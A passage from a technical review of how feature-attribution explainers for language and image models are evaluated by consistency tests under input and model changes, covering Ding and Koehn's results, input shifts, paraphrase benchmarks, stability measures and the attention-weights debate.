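where ā and b̄ are the means. Suppose a model predicts a feminine pronoun after "The nun met Peter" and again after "The woman met Paul", and an explainer returns (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for the first text and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8) for the second. Both lists have a mean of 0.35.

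| Word | a | a − ā | b | b − b̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| nun / woman | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| met | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Peter / Paul | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.0225 |

The products add up to 0.17. The squared deviations add up to 0.33 for each list, so the correlation is 0.17/0.33, or about 0.52. A reader would say the explanations had changed completely, since the first attributes the feminine pronoun to the woman and the second to the man. The correlation is still well above zero because "The" and "met" have low scores in both lists.

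Conversely, if the second list were (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the woman would keep the top score, but the correlation would be only 0.17. Sentence length also affects the correlation. Adding six words that score 0.1 in both lists raises the correlation of the original pair from 0.52 to 0.67, although the explainer has still swapped the woman and the man.

Other measures also miss some changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar input test on a newer language model by rephrasing active sentences as passive ones, and compared the scores by Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. For the nun and Peter, this correlation would be 0.78, so it is even less sensitive to the swap. Directly checking the top features is stricter. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared LIME explanations of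 image classifiers before and after storing the weights with fewer bits. For one network, ResNet18, the average Pearson correlation was 0.825, but only 43% of the pixels in the top 20% of either map were in the top 20% of both.

### Results

| Model | Explainer | Plausibility: Syneval | Plausibility: Winobias | Input consistency: Syneval | Input consistency: Winobias | Model consistency: Syneval | Model consistency: Winobias |
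|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Vanilla gradient | 0.304 | 0.403 | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.082 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.950 | 0.984 | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.453 | 0.071 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.435 |
| QRNN | Vanilla gradient | 0.511 | 0.242 | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.228 | 0.212 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.707 | 0.790 | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.063 |
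| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.797 | 0.768 | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Transformer | Vanilla gradient | 0.723 | 0.781 | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.219 | 0.104 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.895 | 0.994 | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.598 | 0.656 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.450 | 0.310 |

Plausibility is the share of cases that pass, and random scores would pass half the time on these two data sets. The consistency figures are average correlations for what the paper calls the expected scenario. In the plausibility test, this scenario covers the cases where the model predicted the expected tag. The term seems to mean something else in the consistency tests, because the code that Ding and Koehn (2021) released saves scores for both tags on every test case and runs the consistency tests on those files. If so, the columns differ in which tag the scores explain,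 whatever the model predicted.

That would also explain why vanilla gradient has almost identical input consistency in the two scenarios, for example 0.532 and 0.533 for the LSTM on Syneval. With only two tags, anything that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, so the gradients for the two tags point in opposite directions. Reversing the signs in both lists leaves their correlation unchanged. If this reading is right, the Transformer's 0.775 on Winobias was mostly measured on a tag the model did not choose, since it predicted the feminine in only 21.9% of cases.

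SmoothGrad's input consistency on the Transformer is 0.604 for Syneval and 0.775 for Winobias, compared with 0.166 and 0.184 on the QRNN. The swap between the nun and Peter produces 0.52 or more, so a score of 0.604 doesn't show that the same noun usually kept the top score. The gap between the two models is more informative because both processed the same sentences, and it is too large to dismiss. Integrated Gradients is the most consistent explainer on Syneval for the LSTM and the QRNN, so the best explainer depends on the model.

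Model consistency is lower than input consistency in 17 of the 18 comparisons in the table, and in the exception the two differ by 0.002. The lowest figure in the study is 0.010, for SmoothGrad on the QRNN with CoNLL's long documents. On the same documents, SmoothGrad on the Transformer scores 0.688. Ding and Koehn point out that the Transformer lost far more of its parameters than the other two models, so the size of the cut does not explain why its scores changed least.

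It is unclear how high model consistency should be. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared ten copies of a language model with small random changes to their weights, and found an average rank correlation of 0.637 between their attention-based word rankings. This evidence is preliminary and comes from a different explainer and measure. But if such similar copies agree only this much, a model consistency of around 0.6 may not be a bad result for a student with a quarter of the layers.

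### Where plausibility and consistency part ways

Ding and Koehn write that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were consistently more plausible than vanilla gradient. Their results support this in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is the QRNN on CoNLL, where SmoothGrad passes 50.3% of the time and vanilla gradient 66.9%. Plausibility often rose without any gain in consistency. For the LSTM on Syneval, SmoothGrad raises plausibility from 0.304 to 0.950, while input consistency falls from 0.532 to 0.481.

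The contrast between plausibility and consistency is sharpest for the QRNN on Winobias, where SmoothGrad passes the plausibility test 79% of the time but has an input consistency of only 0.184. In one of Ding and Koehn's examples, "grandmother" and "grandson" are replaced with "sister" and "groom". SmoothGrad ranks the feminine noun above the masculine one both times, as it should for a feminine tag, but it gives the other words different scores, which the plausibility test doesn't check.

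Vanilla gradient shows the opposite pattern. Its scores are fairly stable, with an input consistency of 0.566, three times as high, but they pass the plausibility test only 24.2% of the time, much less often than random scores would. Each Winobias sentence has one cue and one attractor, so multiplying all the scores by −1 would turn the failures into passes and raise plausibility to about 76%, while input consistency would stay at exactly 0.566.

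Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, also found no link between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness. They measured plausibility by how far the highest-scored words overlapped with those human annotators had marked, and faithfulness by how well the highest-scored words alone preserved the model's prediction compared with random words. Across three language models, the correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value, though with about 400 examples per model they could not rule out a weak relationship. They used an erasure test, so the result does not directly confirm Ding and Koehn's, but it makes it less likely that the mismatch is specific to correlations between lists.

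Ding and Koehn conclude that explanations are trustworthy only if they do well on both kinds of test. This is a sensible precaution, since the plausibility test can detect reversed scores that the consistency tests miss. But it does so by assuming that the model relies on nouns of the matching number or gender, and Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep such human expectations out of tests of faithfulness.

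### Why the students scored better

Ding and Koehn also ran the plausibility and input tests on the students, and the explanations often did better than those of the teachers. They printed only the best explainer for each student. These are its input consistency figures, again for the expected scenario:

| Model and explainer | Syneval: teacher | Syneval: student | Winobias: teacher | Winobias: student |
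|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.736 | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.820 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.448 | 0.733 | 0.499 | 0.891 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.569 | 0.775 | 0.932 |

The QRNN result is the most surprising. Its student has only one layer fewer, yet consistency on Syneval rises from 0.448 to 0.733, and plausibility with the same explainer rises from 0.797 to 0.981. The sentence pairs are the same for both models, so something about the teacher, not just the noun swaps, must have contributed to its low consistency.

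The results fit two possibilities. The two models may work in much the same way, but the student may be easier to explain, for instance because its output changes more smoothly with its input. Low consistency would then reflect a flaw in the explainer, as Ding and Koehn's definition implies. Alternatively, the student may make its choice differently, perhaps by a simpler route that noun swaps disturb less. The model test would then have compared two mechanisms, and its low correlations would be weak evidence about the explainer.

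### What the study did not measure

A first step towards choosing between them would be to check how often the teacher and student predict the same tag, and with what probability. Ding and Koehn do not report this, but they do report each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It is 17.97 for the Transformer, 24.92 for its student and 28.96 for a network of the student's size trained without a teacher. Distillation closed a little over a third of the gap between that network and the Transformer. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and two models with similar perplexities can make different mistakes.

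Even agreement on every tag would not show that teacher and student have the same mechanism. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compared heat maps of image classifiers and their students, also by Pearson correlation. Students that learned only from the teacher's outputs matched its heat maps less well than students that also learned to imitate relevant parts of its internal activity. The explainer was the same throughout, so a student's training method can itself lower model consistency.

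Ding and Koehn also do not report whether the model predicted the same tag before and after each swap in the input test. The Transformer chose the right grammatical number in only 59.4% of Syneval cases, not far above guessing, and the other two models did about as well. A model with accuracy that low could easily change its answer when one noun replaces another. If it did, some of the low correlations come from pairs that should have had different explanations. Those pairs would have been easy to count, and excluding them would have made a low correlation much stronger evidence against the explainer.

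### Testing one configuration at a time

Ding and Koehn trained about twenty smaller Transformers, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width, to see whether explanation quality follows a pattern. On PTB, Integrated Gradients tended to give more plausible scores for deeper models and SmoothGrad for shallower ones. On CoNLL, SmoothGrad did about equally well at every depth. The other settings showed no clear pattern. Ding and Koehn advise testing explainers on the exact configuration of interest and not generalising the results to others.

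Newer evidence supports this advice. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of words with the highest gradient scores, deleted the rest and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping random words did. For Llama 3.1, keeping the high-gradient words worked better 97.2% of the time when the task was to judge how two sentences are related, but only 46.0% of the time on film sentiment. Rabbi and colleagues found similarly wide variation across architectures. When they reduced the weights from 32 bits to 8, the correlation between LIME explanations before and after was 0.987 for one network and 0.228 for another.

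The advice also applies to Ding and Koehn's own results. SmoothGrad did best on their 16-layer Transformer, but this is weak evidence that it will do best on a current language model, which is far larger and was trained differently. Someone who wants to use it there has to repeat the tests, and should also record whether the predictions stayed the same.

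## Choosing input changes that preserve the mechanism

Ding and Koehn's input test assumes that a language model handles "woman" the way it handles "nun". They could not prove this, and testers rarely can. Some ways of changing an input make such an assumption much easier to defend than others. Here they are, roughly from the best justified to the worst:

| Change to the input | Reason to think the mechanism stays the same | Main doubt |
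|---|---|---|
| Constant shift, with a matching correction to the model | algebra | whether the explainer's baseline should shift too |
| Word swap in a template | the tester controls everything that differs | the model may treat the two words differently |
| Paraphrase | people see the same meaning | models can react to wording |
| Small numerical noise | the input hardly moves | the model may have a threshold nearby |
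| Adversarial edit | the model gives the same answer | the search favors edits that change the mechanism |

### A shift that algebra can justify

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same vector m to every input and correct the network for it. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b, where w is its list of weights and b its bias. Subtracting w · m from the bias cancels the shift:

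w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

After this correction to every first-layer neuron, the later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the predictions stay the same. Strictly speaking, the corrected network is a different function, because it expects shifted inputs. But the shift is like converting Celsius to kelvin, and it would be strange to say that such a conversion alters the decision mechanism.

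A single neuron with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0 receives the input (1, 1). We shift the second feature by 3, so m = (0, 3).

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (2, −4) |

The gradient passes the test. Gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, fails because the score with the largest absolute value moves from the first feature to the second. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is still 1, as it is for any two decreasing lists of two numbers. Ding and Koehn's version of vanilla gradient includes this multiplication, so its scores would generally change if someone shifted their LSTM's word vectors and adjusted the biases to compensate.

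Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One copy took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. Gradients gave identical heat maps for both copies, but gradient times input did not. SmoothGrad had the same result as whichever explainer it averaged.

They also showed that someone could exploit the weakness. To make gradient times input produce any desired list of scores s for one image, choose

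m = s / gradient − x

with the division done pixel by pixel. The shifted input is then s / gradient, and multiplying it by the gradient gives s. They used a drawing of a cat for s and limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible. The network still recognized the digit, but the heat map showed a cat.

### Whether the baseline should shift too

Integrated Gradients failed the digit test with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image as the baseline. "Black" meant the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moved from 0 to −1 along with the pixels. Shifting the pixels in a checkerboard pattern made both baselines fail, because no uniform image then matched the original black.

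For the neuron above, Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. If the data shifts by (0, 3) and the baseline stays at zero, the scores change from (2, −1) to (2, −4). If the baseline also moves to (0, 3), the scores stay at (2, −1). Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that a test "lacks fairness" if it shifts the data but leaves the baseline at zero. When Tan shifted the baseline by the same amount as the pixels, the original heat map returned.

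Tan also reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift, which moves some pixels and not others. That result is hard to reconcile with a proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), which covers a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients. The proof shows that shifting one feature, its baseline value and the model together leaves the scores unchanged, because the distance from baseline to input and the gradient at every point along the way stay the same. Repeating this feature by feature covers a shift of any shape. The correction to the network in Tan's test may have been inexact. A convolutional layer, for instance, uses the same bias at every position, so it cannot cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

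Tan's objection to the fixed baseline seems right. In the shifted example, an input of zeros gives an output of 3, so the scores (2, −4) correctly divide the difference between 1 and 3. The original scores divide the difference between 1 and 0. The habit of using zeros as the baseline, whatever zero means in the data, fails the test. This is still a useful warning, particularly for text, where it is unclear what a word vector of zeros represents.

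If the tester does move the baseline, Integrated Gradients passes automatically, so the tester learns nothing more about it. The gradient also passes automatically under every constant shift, but it fails under an equally harmless change of units. Measuring the second feature in tens changes its value to 0.1 and its weight to −10, so the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (2, −10). According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), a feature's score should not depend on its zero point or units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the same requirement with a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement if the baseline is converted too. Defenders of the gradient can reply that it measures the effect per unit of change, so it should depend on the unit.

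### Paraphrases

Nobody can correct a language model's biases so that "pierced" has exactly the same effect as "stabbed". Template swaps at least limit the difference to chosen words in a fixed sentence. Paraphrases let the tester use natural text, but with weaker justification for assuming that the mechanism is preserved.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, built a benchmark for models that fill in a missing word. A typical item is "The man's eyes were stabbed by broken glass, then he went ___", with the answer "blind". The English part has 3,060 pairs of original and altered texts, which cover grammar, word meaning, factual knowledge, common-sense reasoning and arithmetic. The annotators made three kinds of change:

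- They added, removed or replaced words that should not matter, for example by putting "unfortunately" at the start.
- They replaced an important word with a synonym or related word, such as "stabbed" with "pierced".
- They changed the syntax, for example by turning the passive clause about the man's eyes into an active one with the glass as its subject.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on "human's basic intuition" to judge that these changes preserve the decision mechanism. That intuition is least convincing for the arithmetic items. The English version of RoBERTa-base, one of the models they tested, answered only 1.1% of these correctly, so the way it produced answers had little in common with how a person would solve the problems.

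They measure consistency partly by Pearson correlation and partly by mean average precision (MAP), which compares the order of the words. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the i highest-scored words in the original and the altered text. Then

MAP = (1/k) · Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / i

with i running from 1 to k, the number of words compared. If the order is "stabbed, eyes, glass, broken" for one text and "eyes, stabbed, glass, broken" for the other, the overlaps are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so MAP is 0.75. Reversing the whole order would still give 0.42.

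Random orders also score above zero. If each list contains the top k of n shared words, random orders have an expected MAP of (k + 1)/(2n), which is slightly over 0.5 when the lists include every word. Shen and colleagues seem to have compared only the top words, because some of their scores are as low as 0.38. They kept about 30% of the words for grammar and 60% for arithmetic, so random orders would score roughly 0.15 and 0.3. They don't report a random baseline, although they find that MAP rises as the lists get longer, which would happen even by chance.

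These are the results for English grammar:

| Model | Attention: MAP | Attention: Pearson | Integrated Gradients: MAP | Integrated Gradients: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The Pearson figures are probably too high because, according to a footnote, they include only pairs with a statistically significant correlation. This removes many of the pairs where the scores disagreed most. The figures also leave out syntax changes, because the words were too hard to align.

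Attention has a higher MAP than Integrated Gradients in all 20 comparisons on the English data. Both explainers were applied to the same pairs of texts, so changes in the mechanism cannot explain the gap on their own. But it is unclear which explainer is more faithful, because if some paraphrases did change the mechanism, the larger changes in the Integrated Gradients explanations may have been correct.

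On the Chinese questions about word meaning, RoBERTa-base answered 47.0% correctly before a change of syntax and 31.7% after it, so its predictions must have differed on at least 15% of those pairs. A faithful explainer need not score the two versions alike when the predictions differ. MAP for attention was 0.70 on these pairs, compared with 0.88 when the annotators had altered only dispensable words. The English model's accuracy hardly changed, but its MAP for word meaning also fell, from 0.85 to 0.64, so changed answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lower MAP.

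A related benchmark compares the same kind of consistency with erasure tests. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, collected about 2,000 English pairs for each of three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and answering questions about a passage. These are the sentiment results for RoBERTa-large, with MAP as a percentage:

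| Explainer | MAP | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 75.9 | 0.095 | 0.301 |
| LIME | 62.9 | 0.505 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6 | 0.260 | 0.130 |

Attention is the most consistent explainer, but the words it selects matter least to the prediction by both erasure measures. Wang and colleagues suspect that these measures are inaccurate for attention. A simpler explanation is that attention selects the same words whether or not the prediction depends on them.

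Their benchmark also includes some changes that are meant to alter the explanation. For example, they expect the important words, and perhaps the prediction, to change when "i hate you" becomes "i dislike you". But MAP counts any change in the importance ranking against the explainer, so these pairs should have had a separate score.

### When the scores are right to change

The main objection to all such tests is that the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, as the two cat photos illustrated, and faithful scores would then have to change. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this objection to text and argues that an identical prediction is weak evidence of similar reasoning. With only two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time.

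To show that a model's reasoning can change while its prediction stays the same, the researchers needed to observe the reasoning without an explainer. They trained select-then-predict models and treated the selected words as a sign of the reasoning. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. The search found versions whose selected words had no overlap with the original selection for 31.8% of film reviews when it could replace 10% of the words, and for 50.5% when it could replace 20%. They counted synonyms as the same word, so the replacements themselves do not explain the lack of overlap.

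The experiment has two weaknesses. First, as Jacovi and Goldberg found in such models, the selector may determine the answer before it selects anything, so two different selections could come from the same reasoning. Second, the search was for the worst case, so we can infer little from it about an ordinary paraphrase.

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) replaced single words in film reviews with close synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". People judged that 91 of 100 replacements checked kept the same sentiment. When the prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. Most of these changes affected a single word, but in the first model about 70% of them were at a word other than the one replaced.

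The two studies suggest that a single synonym often shifts the evidence a little, while a complete change of evidence takes a deliberate search. That makes adversarial edits the worst choice for testing an explainer. Ju and colleagues discuss an attack in which Sinha and colleagues changed fewer than 10% of the words on average and reduced the rank correlation of Integrated Gradients and LIME scores by over 20%. Sinha and colleagues searched for edits that changed the scores, and such a search is likely to find edits that change the mechanism. If one edit in ten changes the mechanism and the search tries 30 independent edits, the chance that at least one of them changes it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A faithful explainer's scores would tend to change most on those edits.

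Ju and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to make the model more robust before the test, for instance by training it on adversarial examples, but the tester would then be judging the explainer on a different model from the one in use. The other is to leave out predictions the model makes with low confidence. This takes little effort and would have been appropriate for Ding and Koehn's Syneval data, where the models did little better than guessing.

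### Requiring the same probabilities

A stricter condition is that the model's probability for its answer must hardly change. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, replace up to four words with synonyms and allow the probability to change by at most 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for an LSTM. Within these limits, they search for the replacements that most disturb an explainer's ranking of the words. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is the explainer's stability. These are the results for BERT:

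| Explainer | Film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp reviews | News (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 |

The random scores used as a control are negative because the search picks the worst of many edits, so LIME's score of 0.002 on Yelp, though poor, is still better than chance.

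Some of LIME's instability may come from its own random sampling. Yin and colleagues gave it between 100 and 800 altered copies of each text. Yelp reviews average about 120 words, so LIME's regression has to estimate many scores from little data. A tester can check this by running LIME twice on the same review. The mechanism stays the same because the input does, so any difference between the two runs comes from LIME.

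The replacements sometimes changed the meaning of the text. In one news story, "general motors" became "comprehensive motors" and a price of just over a billion became just over a trillion. BERT's probability changed by 0.00, but the rank correlation for DeepLIFT fell to 0.317. It is hard to tell whether DeepLIFT was wrong, because the story had changed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability may come from the model rather than the explainer, although they tried to keep the model's behavior similar.

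Even identical probabilities do not guarantee the same mechanism. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = max(2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂)

At (1, 0.9), the first expression is larger and the output is 2.9. At (0.9, 1), the second expression is larger and the output is again 2.9. The gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and both gradients correctly describe the effect of a small change in the input. A tester who saw only that two similar inputs gave the same output would conclude that the gradient was unreliable.

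*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* mentions that researchers have recently adapted explainers to outputs of more than one token. When a model writes whole answers, paraphrasing the question may change the wording of the answer, and the scores would then explain different outputs. The tester can avoid this by fixing one answer, recording its probability under both versions of the question and explaining only that answer. This is also a sensible way to run Pramanik and colleagues' active-to-passive test on a newer language model.

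### Dividing by the change inside the model

Numerical inputs allow much smaller changes than text does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a little noise to an input and divide the change in the importance scores by the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the model behaves the same way at both points. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and found noisy copies of points that kept their label even though the network's internal representation of them resembled that of the other class. They think an explanation should change where the model's behavior changes.

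They therefore compare the change in the scores with a change in the model. Let e and e′ be the lists of scores for the original and the noisy input, and let r and r′ be the activity of a hidden layer. Their relative representation stability is

max over x′ of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(r − r′)/r‖, ε)

where the divisions by e and r go entry by entry, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted label. Despite its name, a higher value means less stability. Relative input stability uses the input in place of r, and relative output stability divides by the plain change in the outputs before the model turns them into a label. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists all three in its account of existing stability measures.

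The function above shows how much depends on the choice of divisor. A small network can compute it in two layers. The first layer computes a = 2x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ + 2x₂. The second passes on b and computes max(0, a − b), and the output is their sum. Between (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the relative change in the gradient has size √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.118.

| Divide by the change in | Size of that change | Ratio |
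|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.149 | 7.5 |
| First layer | 0.050 | 22.5 |
| Second layer | 1.001 | 1.1 |
| Output | 0 | 1,118 if ε = 0.001 |

The gradient is correct at both points, but its ratio ranges from 1.1 to over 1,000. Only the second layer reflects the network's switch from one expression to the other. Dividing by a representation can therefore answer the objection of Ju and colleagues, but only if the tester picks the layer where the mechanism changes, which requires knowing something about the mechanism. Dividing by the output is worse because it penalizes the explainer most when the model reaches exactly the same output through a different mechanism. The formula also divides by the original scores, with no safeguard for scores of zero.

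Agarwal and colleagues applied the three measures to models of credit risk, bail decisions and income, using 100 test cases per model and 50 noisy copies of each case. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. This is unsurprising because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, but averaging would smooth out a real switch, such as the one in the example, as readily as noise.

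In networks built from units of the form max(0, z), a tester can check more directly whether the mechanism has changed. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as the same units are on, the network applies the same weighted sum to the input. The tester can compare which units are on before and after adding noise and discard the pairs where they differ. In the example, the unit that computes max(0, a − b) is on at (1, 0.9) and off at (0.9, 1), so the tester would discard that pair rather than count it against the gradient. On the remaining pairs the gradient stays the same and passes automatically, but the check can still expose faults in explainers such as LIME. Language models mostly lack such distinct on and off states because their attention weights vary continuously with the input, so a tester would have to decide how large an internal change to allow.

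## Choosing model changes that preserve the mechanism

Edits that leave a network's function unchanged, such as reordering its hidden units, cannot show that explainers like gradients or SHAP are unfaithful, because these explainers depend only on the function. A more informative test needs a second model whose function differs on some inputs. Researchers usually believe that this model still has the same mechanism because it makes similar predictions.

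Models with similar predictions can have very different gradients. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradient of f is always 1, while the gradient of g is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. Vanilla gradient is correct for both functions and would still fail a consistency test. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would pass, because with a single feature its score is the change in output from the baseline. With two real networks, a tester can compare outputs only on a sample of inputs, and so can't be sure they are close everywhere, as they are here.

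### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument from equal predictions is about attention. Jain and Wallace trained text classifiers and question-answering models built on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state hₜ for each word. An attention layer then computes a weight αₜ for each hidden state, and a binary classifier's output is

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

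where θ is a list of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the weights.

In one experiment in "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. For one scathing film review, where attention focused on the word "waste", shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In another experiment, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon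 divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The search often found weights close to this maximum.

The result is less surprising because very different sets of weights can give the same output. Suppose a text has three words for which θ · hₜ is 4, 0 and 2. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) don't overlap, but both give a weighted sum of 2. A film review in this data averages 179 words, so 178 weights can vary freely while only one output has to stay constant. The search should fail mainly when all the evidence is in a few words. If the three values were 4, 0 and 0 and the output required a sum of 4, all the weight would have to stay on the first word. Jain and Wallace found such an exception in hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a handful of words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

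Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no model had produced the alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it false.

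They then trained the missing second models. Each adversary was a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions on a whole data set while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original. For a binary classifier, TVD is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and λ sets how much this matters compared with imitation.

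Before using the adversaries, they checked that attention was doing any work. On two sets of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by less than 0.01, so they dropped both. These are the results for the other four data sets, with the best adversary whose weights differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average:

| Data set | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Average difference in probability | Average difference in weights (maximum 0.69) |
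|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST (film sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb (film sentiment) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

On IMDb, a network trained only to imitate the original (λ = 0) differed from it by 0.011 in probability and 0.043 in attention weights. The adversary's attention weights were about nine times as far from the original's, while its probabilities differed by 0.003 more. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points, and for patients without diabetes the attention weights varied widely even without an adversary.

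So far this supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main counterevidence comes from a simpler classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbors. They supplied it with fixed attention weights from various sources and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
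| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights greatly reduced its performance on three of the four data sets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures real information about which words matter.

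This is probably true, but it reveals little about faithfulness. The adversaries in this experiment (λ = 0.001) were more extreme than those in the earlier table, and the diabetes adversary was a poor imitation, with an F1 score of only 0.690. More importantly, an LSTM's hidden state at one word also contains information about the surrounding words. An adversary could put its weight on "was" because the hidden state there contained information about "waste". Those weights would be useless to a classifier that receives only "was", but they would accurately show which hidden state the adversary used. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. On IMDb, attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradient scores in the LSTM, but about 0.65 in a simpler model whose hidden states did not mix information across words.

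Whether the adversaries are evidence that attention is unfaithful depends on how the mechanism is defined. If it is the algorithm, the adversary and the original have different mechanisms because they weight the hidden states differently, and the attention weights correctly reflect that difference. If it is the function on realistic inputs, the two networks have nearly the same mechanism, and attention fails the consistency test. The experiment therefore cannot show that attention is unfaithful under the algorithm definition, but anyone who adopts that definition should read the weights as a description of one step in the network, not as importance scores for words.

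The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), moving the attention weights usually made the new model a worse imitation of the original when the original had also learned to predict masked words than when it had not. Binary classifiers with ordinary training may be unusually easy to attack.

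### How closely students copy their teachers

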